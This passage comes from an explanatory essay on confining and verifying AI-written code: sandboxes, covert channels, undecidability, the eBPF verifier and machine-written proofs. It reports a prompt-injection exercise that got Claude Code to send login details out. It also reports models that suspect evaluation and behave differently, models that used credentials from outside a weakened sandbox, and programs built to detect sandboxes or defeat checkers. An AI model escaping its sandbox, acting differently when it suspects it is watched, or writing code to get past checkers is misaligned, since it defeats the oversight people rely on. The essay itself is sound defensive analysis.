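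Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and has its own version of most Linux system calls. When a program requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. The program can reach only the files and connections that the sandbox's settings allow. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel to get out, and the two share no code.

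The extra kernel slows system calls. Young and colleagues found that simple ones took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long, about half a millisecond instead of 2.4 microseconds. These measurements are from 2019, and gVisor has changed since. Calculations are no slower, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, because the processor runs them directly. A script that opens one file and then calculates for a minute would therefore take almost no extra time, while one that opens a million small files could take several minutes longer.

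A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, so the program gets its own full kernel. Even a program that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and processor features help enforce the boundary. People still have to trust the processor, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and a monitor program that imitates the disk and network card. The usual monitor, QEMU, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker, a monitor with about 50,000 lines, for the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). It leaves out devices that short cloud programs don't need, such as sound and USB.

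Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start. Firecracker's take about an eighth of a second, and each uses about 3 megabytes of memory beyond what its program gets, compared with 131 megabytes for QEMU. AWS runs its customers' programs in Firecracker virtual machines, often thousands on one server. Firecracker, the monitor that manages these virtual machines, runs in a further sandbox with a filter that allows only 24 system calls, in case a program inside a virtual machine exploits a flaw in the monitor.

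Anjali and colleagues compared how much each arrangement uses the host's kernel. They ran the same four kinds of work on each and counted the lines of kernel code that ran at least once.

| Arrangement | System calls allowed to the host's kernel | Lines of the host's kernel that ran |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | All, over 350 | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
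| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

The host's kernel ran more code under gVisor and Firecracker than with no isolation at all, even though both allow far fewer system calls than a container. This is partly because the kernel does some of the isolating. Allowing fewer system calls may therefore not reduce the kernel code an attacker can exploit. But the program can't necessarily steer the code that the kernel runs for gVisor's Sentry, because the Sentry makes its own calls instead of passing on the program's. The number of allowed calls is probably a better guide to the risk than the amount of kernel code run, though neither measures actual flaws.

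WebAssembly works differently from all of these. It is a code format that browser makers developed to run fast programs inside web pages. A program in this format has no system calls. It can only calculate in its own block of memory and call the functions that the surrounding application gives it. If the application provides no function for opening files, the program can't open any. People have to trust the software that translates WebAssembly for the processor, as well as every function the application provides. These sandboxes start quickly, but the program and all its libraries have to be available in the format. A Python script, for instance, needs a WebAssembly version of Python.

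Agache and colleagues considered a related method, in which the software that runs a programming language keeps programs apart. They rejected it because their customers need to run any Linux program. They also noted that programs are harder to protect against side-channel attacks when they share a process. In these attacks, an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long an operation takes.

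### A policy for one script

Suppose the online shop asks an AI system for a Python script that reads last year's orders and calculates the average order value for each month. An employee runs the script in gVisor under the following policy.

| Resource | What the policy allows | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Readable files | A copy of the order file without names or addresses, plus Python and its libraries | Other files don't exist inside the sandbox, so opening one fails |
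| Writable folder | One empty folder for results, up to 100 megabytes | Writing anywhere else fails, as does writing more |
| Network | None | Every attempt to connect fails |
| Time | 60 seconds | A timer outside the sandbox stops the script |
| Memory | 1 gigabyte | The host's kernel stops the script |

Now suppose that the script also tries to open the shop's customer file, perhaps because the AI system decided that averages for each region would be useful. This is what happens:

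1. Python makes a system call to open the file.
2. The Sentry intercepts the call, so it never reaches the host's kernel.
3. The Sentry asks a helper program, the Gofer, which manages the files that the policy allows.
4. The customer file isn't among them, so the Sentry returns an error to the script.
5. The script stops with an error message, unless it contains instructions for handling the error.

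If the script stops, the employee learns what it tried to do and can decide whether the request was reasonable. But if the script handles the error, it may leave out the regions and finish normally, and the employee learns about the attempt only if the sandbox records it.

The Sentry can't enforce every line of the policy. A script stuck in an endless calculation makes no system calls, so the Sentry has nothing to block. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that gVisor relies on the host's kernel to stop programs from using up the machine's resources.

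File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a program without network limits could send out any sensitive file it can read, while one without file limits could escape the sandbox and so gain network access.

Even this policy lets the script pass on data through the results folder. The script could copy every order into the results, and if the employee then emailed the results to a supplier, the supplier would have the orders too. The policy limits the harm by removing the names and addresses beforehand.

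The sandbox also leaves covert channels open. Suppose the script could signal one bit per second to another program on the same machine by varying its processor use. In 60 seconds it could send 60 bits, far too few for the order file but enough for a ten-character password at 6 bits per character. The time limit therefore also caps the leak, as Lampson suggested, and least privilege reduces the risk further by keeping passwords out of the sandbox.

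### Sandboxes in use

OpenAI needed a sandbox when it tested Codex, an early code-writing model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the model 164 programming problems and generated 200 programs for each. Automatic tests had to run all 32,800 programs to see whether they worked, and there were far too many to read first. The researchers considered this a security risk because generated programs are often wrong and because Codex's training data came from GitHub, which is known to contain malicious programs.

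"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes a sandbox designed to prevent generated programs from changing the host or the network, installing themselves permanently, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. gVisor protected the host, and a firewall blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment. The limits could be this strict because the programs only had to pass some tests.

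Coding agents are harder to confine because they must work on a user's real project. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes different arrangements for three products. The claude.ai chatbot runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, in a sandbox built from operating system features. It can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains the folder the user selected but not the user's stored login details.

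Anthropic chose the stronger boundary for Cowork because its users often can't judge a shell command, while most users of Claude Code are programmers who can. Claude Code's sandbox is also looser than the shop's policy. It lets programs read files outside the project, so keeping those files private depends mostly on the network limit.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use. The agent runs commands within the sandbox's limits without asking, and the limits also apply to any program those commands start. If a program tries to reach a new internet address, the user gets a request and can allow it. This makes the limits partly negotiable, unlike those in the shop's policy.

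The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions, and a sandbox with very loose limits could reduce them even more. Fewer interruptions may still have made people safer, since people refuse fewer dangerous commands after a long series of approval requests.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 gives more direct evidence that limiting file and network access is useful. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a seemingly routine task that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude completed the task in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that the model's safeguards are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, and the user had asked for this one. Blocking the connection or keeping the login details out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft regardless of who made the request. All 25 attempts used the same request, so the result isn't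 a general failure rate.

Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that considered Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The software is blocked by the same boundary that confines Claude. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as watching them live.

### What a clean run leaves open

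If its isolating software works, a sandbox guarantees that a program's effects during a run stay within set limits. This guarantee is valuable because it covers every program, including one with a backdoor. But people often run a program in a sandbox to find out whether it's safe to use elsewhere, and a run without trouble gives much weaker assurance of that.

Suppose the shop tests its nightly deletion program 1,000 times in a sandbox and nothing goes wrong. If the program fails at random with probability p on each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.003 that is about 5%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But this calculation assumes that later runs resemble the tests. A program that fails only after a certain date will pass every test run before that date, however many there are.

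A program may also be able to detect that it's in a sandbox. This is easy in gVisor, which responds to requests for the kernel's start-up messages with invented ones, such as "Committing treasure map to memory". Even without these messages, a program could look for missing features or unusually slow system calls. The script that unpacked the XZ backdoor also checked its environment before it acted.

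The AI system that writes the code may also suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If the suspicion affects the code they write, the programs they write in a test may differ from those they write for customers.

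The shop can run its order script only once, in the sandbox, on the real orders. The employee then keeps the results and discards the program, so it cannot behave differently in a later run.

For this to work, the employee has to discard the whole sandbox along with the script. Lambda, the AWS service that uses Firecracker, keeps a virtual machine for up to 12 hours and reuses it for repeated runs of the same program. Agache and colleagues show a short program that returns a higher number each time it runs, because its counter survives from one run to the next. Reusing the machine saves time, but it breaks Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no information between runs. The results also have to be plain data. If the script leaves behind a second script or a spreadsheet with macros, someone may later run that code outside the sandbox.

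Discarding helps less with the nightly deletion program. The shop could generate a new program every night and run it once in a new sandbox, but the program would still need permission to delete accounts. The sandbox can block access to the payment records and the internet, but it can't distinguish old accounts from active ones, so it would allow the program to delete every active customer's account. According to gVisor, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still has access to everything the sandbox allows. A program with a mistake in it has the same access.

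Narrower permissions can reduce this risk. The shop could allow the program only to mark accounts as old, and have a separate program delete them after a week unless someone objects. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets code read and write the files in a folder but not delete them. The code can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

A permission can also allow more than the person who granted it expects. In one case, data left Cowork's virtual machine through an internet address that the product needs to work. The service at that address also accepted uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic has since restricted the connection and now treats allowing an address as allowing every function available there.

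The isolating software also has flaws. gVisor doesn't stop side-channel attacks on the processor, so the host has to defend against them. AWS turned off a feature on its Firecracker machines that lets two programs share a processor core, partly to prevent such attacks. Anthropic found that the established components it used, including gVisor, were dependable, but a network filter it wrote itself failed. That is a reason to prefer widely used isolating software, which attackers and researchers have probed for years. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

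If the sandbox holds, the order script can affect the world only through the table it leaves in the results folder. As with a forecast, somebody has to read the table and decide what to do. A sandbox can therefore restore premise 2, the power to refuse an output before it takes effect, for programs that only calculate. It can't do this for a program meant to change something outside the sandbox, unless the change waits for approval.

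The table may still be wrong even if the sandbox works perfectly. If the script counted cancelled orders as sales, the shop's manager might order too much stock. Lampson noted that a customer with wrong results has evidence of the fault, whereas a leak usually leaves none. That evidence helps only someone who can recognise the error, and the shop asked for the script because nobody there knew the averages. Lampson saw no general technical solution to wrong results "short of program certification", which means checking the program itself.

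## Checking a program before it runs: limits, restricted languages and proofs

Certifying a program means establishing, before it runs, what it will and won't do. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no computer can do this for every program. If one could, premise 3 of the narrow-output argument would hold for code. Harmful programs would always be recognisable, and nobody would have to depend on human reviewers, who miss many flaws.

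Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. It rules out any method that always finishes and correctly answers a question about behavior for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program contains the word DELETE, but no method can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a customer's account.

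Franco and Gershenson (2026) give a formal version in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Let C be a set of programs that, for any two programs computing the same function, contains either both or neither. Unless C is empty or contains every program, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to C.

The reason is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the online shop had a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes accounts. Someone could take any program M and write a new program that simulates M and, if M stops, deletes the accounts. Running the checker on the new program would then show whether M stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

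The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Many individual programs are still easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints "hello" and stops clearly doesn't delete anything.

### Catching violations and confirming compliance

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines which part of checking a program before it runs is impossible. In its model, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook requires a certificate for every verdict, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

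If a program breaks the rule "never delete the customer table", the certificate can be the number of steps it takes to delete the table. The gatekeeper checks this by running a copy for that many steps. Every violating program has such a number, so a gatekeeper with unlimited time would eventually catch them all. But a program that has complied for a trillion steps may delete the table on the next one. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof, can clear some programs. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can clear every compliant program without also clearing a harmful one.

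Pérez-Acle's example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). A short program goes through the even numbers and deletes the customer table if it finds one that isn't such a sum. Anyone can read the program and see what it does, but it is harmless only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026, and nobody knew of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program would therefore pass every test of practical length, but nobody could certify that it was harmless.

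A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was in the same position until that month, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A gatekeeper could now clear that program. New mathematics can enlarge the set of programs that people can certify, but the set will never include every harmless one.

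Some rules are even harder to check, such as the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request. No checking procedure can confirm every program that complies with these rules, or every program that violates them. For example, a program that hasn't answered a request yet may be stuck or just slow.

Suppose a rulebook is sound, meaning it never clears a violating program, and its checking procedure takes up n bits. Pérez-Acle also shows that this rulebook fails to clear some compliant program q of about n bits. The program q searches through all possible certificates for one that clears q, and deletes the customer table if it finds one. If the rulebook cleared q, then q would find the certificate and delete the table, so the rulebook wouldn't be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never clears q, which means q is compliant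 because it searches forever without deleting anything.

Adding a rule that clears q doesn't solve the problem, because the longer rulebook omits another program. "About n bits" leaves out a fixed addition, which matters for short rulebooks. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the addition was about 940 characters each time.

### What a time limit costs

Many systems stop a program after a set time, which makes the question decidable. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program deletes the table within T steps by running it in a sandbox for T steps.

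No checker that is always right can be much faster than this for every program. A program can contain a copy of the checker and run it on the program's own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program deletes the table, and otherwise it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives well before the limit is therefore wrong. An always-correct checker must spend about T steps on this program, roughly as many as running it in the sandbox would take. A faster checker must give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs.

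The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has done nothing wrong after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will go on repeating itself. But even 64 bits of memory allow 2⁶⁴ states, far too many to check. Franco and Gershenson come to a similar conclusion about AI agents that write and run programs. With limits on memory and running time, people can in principle decide whether an agent will run a dangerous program, but the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable in the worst case.

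### Ordinary programs and hostile ones

These theorems are about the worst case. To see how often the problem arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and they usually did so early. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

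He then tested eight checkers, each against a program designed to contradict it. Only the checker that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right every time. The other seven failed on the programs designed against them at every time limit he tried. The obstruction hardly affects random programs, but it defeats a fast checker whenever a program's author writes the program to contradict it.

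Generated code isn't random, however. Its unintended flaws may appear only under rare conditions, as the leap-day error in the shop's program does, so short tests would probably catch fewer of them than these figures suggest. And an AI system trying to get a harmful program past a checker would be a hostile author, especially if it had seen the checker's code.

### Sets that leave out some safe programs

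A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the programs that people actually need. The gatekeeper needs a set A that it can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

In words, A contains every program that people need and no forbidden one. It may leave out any number of other safe programs. Unlike the answer list of a low-bandwidth oracle, A can be infinite. For example, A could contain every two-instruction program that loads a number and returns it. There are infinitely many such programs, all harmless, and a checker can recognise each from its text.

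Including enough useful programs is difficult. Pérez-Acle measured how much a crude set excludes, using every possible model of a program with three, four or five internal states. The simplest safe set contains only models in which the forbidden action never occurs. It included 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more refined check would include more. For the shop, the set of programs without a delete command contains the script that averages order values but excludes the nightly deletion program.

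A restricted language builds such a set into the rules of the language. The Linux kernel has relied on one for years.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets programmers load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. They write these programs in eBPF, whose name originally stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter". An error inside a kernel can crash the whole computer, as the CrowdStrike update did on Windows, so Linux checks each eBPF program with a tool called the verifier before running it.

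The verifier follows the paths the program might take and tracks the kind and range of values each variable can hold. Suppose a program reads one byte from a network packet and uses it to select an entry in a 100-entry table. A byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the program might read beyond the end of the table, and the verifier rejects it. If the programmer allows the lookup only when the byte is below 100, the range on that path shrinks to 0–99, and the verifier accepts the program.

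| What the program does | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|
| Reads the first 14 bytes of a packet after checking that the packet is long enough | Accepts |
| Reads the same bytes without checking | Rejects, even if every packet on that network is longer |
| Repeats a step at most 100 times | Accepts, since a change to Linux in 2019 |
| Repeats a step until some event happens, with no fixed limit | Rejects |
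| Uses the result of a table lookup without checking that the lookup found anything | Rejects |
| Does something safe, but has so many branches that the analysis exceeds a million instructions | Rejects |

The verifier rejects some safe programs. Suppose i is a number from 0 to 99 and j = 99 − i. The sum i + j is always 99, but the verifier tracks the two ranges separately and calculates that the sum could be anything from 0 to 198. It would reject a program that used the sum to select one of the table's 100 entries. The programmer then has to add an unnecessary check or rewrite the program.

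The verifier also accepts programs that nobody would want. It protects the kernel's memory and ensures that each program finishes, but it doesn't check whether the program does what it is meant to do. A filter that discards every packet would pass the check, even though it would cut the shop off from the internet.

The protection fails if the verifier makes a mistake. In 2020 the researcher Manfred Paul used an eBPF program to take control of a Linux computer at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. The verifier had calculated the wrong range for some 32-bit operations, so it accepted a program that could read and change memory it should never have reached.

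In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had found more than 100 bugs in the verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The count doesn't separate bugs that let unsafe programs through from those that only made the verifier reject safe ones. The models also found several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a general-purpose language whose "safe" part is supposed to prevent programs from using memory they have already given up. The compiler had accepted a program that was written entirely in safe Rust but still used memory it had given up.

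With a restricted language, people therefore need to trust one checker instead of the many programs written in the language. Experts can concentrate on that checker, but the eBPF verifier has grown to more than 20,000 lines. AI systems that can find its bugs may also be able to write programs that exploit them.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Some programs are so small and simple that people can check them completely. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, an AI system that searched for faster ways to sort short lists of numbers. AlphaDev treated programming as a game in which each move added one processor instruction. It ran each candidate program on test lists and scored the program on correctness and speed.

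AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written routine the researchers compared it with, and its routine for five numbers has 42 instead of 46. After a public review, the maintainers of LLVM's C++ standard library adopted new sorting code based on these routines. Programs all over the world use this library, so an error would have spread widely.

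For routines this small, testing can amount to a proof. A routine that only compares numbers and moves them around behaves the same way for 3, 1, 2 as for 300, 100, 200, because only the order matters. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. If the routine sorts one example of each order correctly, it sorts every list of that length correctly. This works because the routine has no loops that might run forever and its infinitely many inputs fall into a few hundred groups.

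The shop's nightly program has neither advantage in full. Its loop ends because the number of accounts is finite, but nobody can sort all possible customer databases into 541 groups.

### What a restricted language cannot express

A language in which every program finishes can't express a web server, which has to keep waiting for the next request. Systems often get around this by putting the endless loop outside the restricted program. An eBPF program, for instance, processes one packet and stops, and the kernel runs it again for the next.

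It's harder to build the purpose of a program into a language. The shop could design a small language in which the only way to affect an account is an action called "retire", which first checks that the last login was more than three years ago. No program that an AI system wrote in this language could delete an active customer's account. But the language might have no way to refer to gift cards, so a program written in it couldn't keep the account of a customer who still has money on one. Somebody would have to extend the language and check it again whenever the shop needed something new.

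*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends a related approach in which AI models combine parts that people have already verified, instead of writing their own login system each time. The parts can be as complex as necessary, since only experts write them. But a program can still combine safe parts in a harmful way.

### Programs that come with a proof

Proof-carrying code allows programs in an ordinary, unrestricted language, but asks the author for evidence. George Necula developed the idea with Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has four steps:

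1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
2. The author writes a program and a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the program itself, exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line. The computer runs the program only if every line follows from the ones before it.

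The owner doesn't need to trust the author, who may be a stranger, an attacker or an AI system. If someone changes the program after the author wrote the proof, step 3 normally produces a different statement to prove, and the old proof fails. If the old proof still passes, the changed program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this with network filters, the job eBPF's ancestor was built to do. They wrote the filters directly in processor instructions. Because the proofs had already shown the filters were safe, the computer didn't need to check them as they ran, and they were faster than filters made by the usual methods.

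Rice's theorem doesn't prevent any of this. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, explains that the checker only has to check one proof about one program, not decide whether programs in general obey the policy. The checker rejects safe programs that have no known proof, such as the Goldbach program.

This division of labor suits AI systems, which are often capable but unreliable. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. By contrast, a model's written explanation of why its code is safe may persuade a reader even if it is wrong.

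People still have to trust the checker. Lean's core, the kernel, is a small piece of code, but Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so more than one can check a proof. These versions could share mistakes, as independently written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but a false proof would have to exploit the same mistake in every version.

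In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed this as a way to control AI far more capable than people. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argued that people could check such a system's proofs without understanding it or being as intelligent, because even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. They also wanted chips that run only programs whose proofs pass the check.

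The proposal is strongest where people can state exactly what they want, because a proof can't be more precise than the statement it proves. A rule that a chip must stop working after a certain date is fairly easy to write in mathematical form, but nobody has such a form for a rule against harming people.

### AI systems that write the proofs

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that only a few important programs were formally verified. The best-known is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself (Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025)).

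Amrollahi and colleagues measured how well two AI models could write programs and prove that they met a specification, using two collections of programming tasks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task came with a specification in Lean. The model first wrote a program. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification, and saw Lean's error messages after each failure.

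| | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 142 | 136 | 60 | 44 |
| Programs the model also proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |

The models also tried to prove the remaining programs wrong, but never succeeded. Most of those programs may well have been correct, so a missing proof does not mean that a program contains an error.

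The test also limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, which gave the models little room to work. In Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, the same Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent and proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A person guided it and gave it an existing proof about a similar stage as a template, but wrote none of the new proof code. The earlier proof had taken human experts several months.

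Inc. Russia reports that a newer AI tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500. A comparable task had previously taken three specialists five months.

### A proof for 239 programs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest project of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to some of its functions.

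Claude turned the tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that Claude proved for 239 of the test programs:

*For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point in the program, such as "this length is never negative". The theorem is about programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory.

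No amount of testing could establish this property, because the number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination an ordinary test would be very unlikely to try. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then proved the property for the repaired version.

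The theorems are about compiled machine code, so they also avoid the problem Thompson demonstrated. If a compiler had added something that could crash the program, the proof would have failed even if the source code was clean.

The proofs contain 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times as many as seL4's. The work took a few weeks, according to Anthropic. No one could read all the proofs, but this isn't necessary because the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, checked them.

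However, comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress. The seL4 team proved that their kernel does everything its specification prescribes, while the 239 theorems only rule out certain failures. An image library would still satisfy them if it turned every photograph into a black square. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too. Still, crashes and memory errors are among the flaws that attackers use most, and a full proof like seL4's was never realistic for most of these libraries.

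### The specification gap

A proof can rule out a backdoor that tests would probably miss. Suppose a specification says that a login program admits a user only if the password matches the stored one. A program that also accepted a second, secret password would break this rule for one input. Because a proof covers all inputs, no one could prove that this program follows the rule.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. The shop might specify that its program deletes an account if and only if the last login was more than three years ago. An AI system could write a program and a correct proof that it meets this specification, and the customer with money on a gift card would still lose that money. A test can reveal such an error by accident, when somebody looks at the deleted accounts and recognises a name, but a proof checker can't,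 because it has nothing to compare the specification with.

A small omission can make a specification almost worthless. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of its main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, and it doesn't cover files made by other programs, which is what an attacker would send. The agents proved other theorems too, but someone who reads only that the program is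 "verified" can't tell which.

Even a translation can have an unclear specification. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python. All three wrote the obvious version. In C, adding 1 to the largest number that fits has no defined result, whereas Python produces a larger number. Whether the translation is correct depends on what the original programmer expected in that case, which can't be determined from the code.

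Some requirements are also hard to state in the usual programming languages. Most have no way to express, for example, that a password checker should take the same time whether the first letter is right or wrong. If the times differed, an attacker could use them to guess the password letter by letter.

Somebody therefore has to write the specification and judge whether it captures what people want. Metz makes this point in *Cyber Defence* and adds that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use a program. An AI system could write the specification too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this may give developers a false sense of security (Inc. Russia). The shop's agent could repeat its wrong idea of "used" in the specification.

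A specification is usually much shorter than the program and far shorter than the proof, so reading it is a better use of a person's time. Even with a proof, someone still has to read the specification, which is written in a mathematical language that few people can read.

### Where the proof stops

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and must stay consistent with each other. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results, and some undermined the verification itself. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that read files or use the network. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

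kirancodes found much the same in lean-zip. He removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had it attack the program for a weekend. In more than 105 million runs with generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve the memory. The other was in Lean's own runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. CompCert had a similar history, since an earlier study found bugs only in the parts that its authors hadn't verified.

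The bug in the runtime shows how much a proof can depend on. For one of its verification projects, the Ethereum Foundation lists what people still have to trust, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate programs into the language of the proof, and the exact wording of the theorems.

The processor may also fail to follow its description. Heat, radiation or an attacker can change a bit in memory, and a proof that assumes perfect hardware doesn't apply when that happens. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built a system called LAPSE for proofs that allow for such faults. The user describes which faults may occur, and the proof covers every run that includes them. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the hardware, because a fault outside the user's description can break it.

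Two verified programs can also fail when used together. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are safe individually may behave unsafely as a group. The shop's backup and deletion programs could each have a perfect proof and still do damage if they ran in the wrong order.

Inc. Russia reports a similar experience from Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults. Antithesis sells testing, so Wilson has a reason to stress this, but his account agrees with what Fonseca's team found. That team built a testing tool that focuses on the borders of verified code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

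## Whether a system that only writes code is narrow

Sandboxes, restricted languages and proofs apply to a program after an AI system has written it. Premise 4 of the narrow-output argument is that the system itself, if built for one kind of output, lacks abilities in other areas. A company that buys a system that only writes code might therefore expect it to be more like a chess engine than a general chatbot.

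### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its output format, its subject knowledge or its effects. A system with a narrow format produces only one kind of output, such as chess moves. One with narrow knowledge is competent in only one field, and one with narrow effects has outputs that can change only a small part of the world.

| System | Output format | Subject knowledge | Effects |
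|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Moves | Chess | One game |
| AlphaDev | Processor instructions | Sorting short lists | Programs all over the world |
| Chatbot behind a yes-or-no filter | Two answers | Almost everything | Whatever people decide because of the answer |
| General code writer, programs confined to a sandbox | Code | Almost everything | A file of results, and what people do with it |
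| General code writer, programs run on a company's live systems | Code | Almost everything | Whatever those systems can reach |

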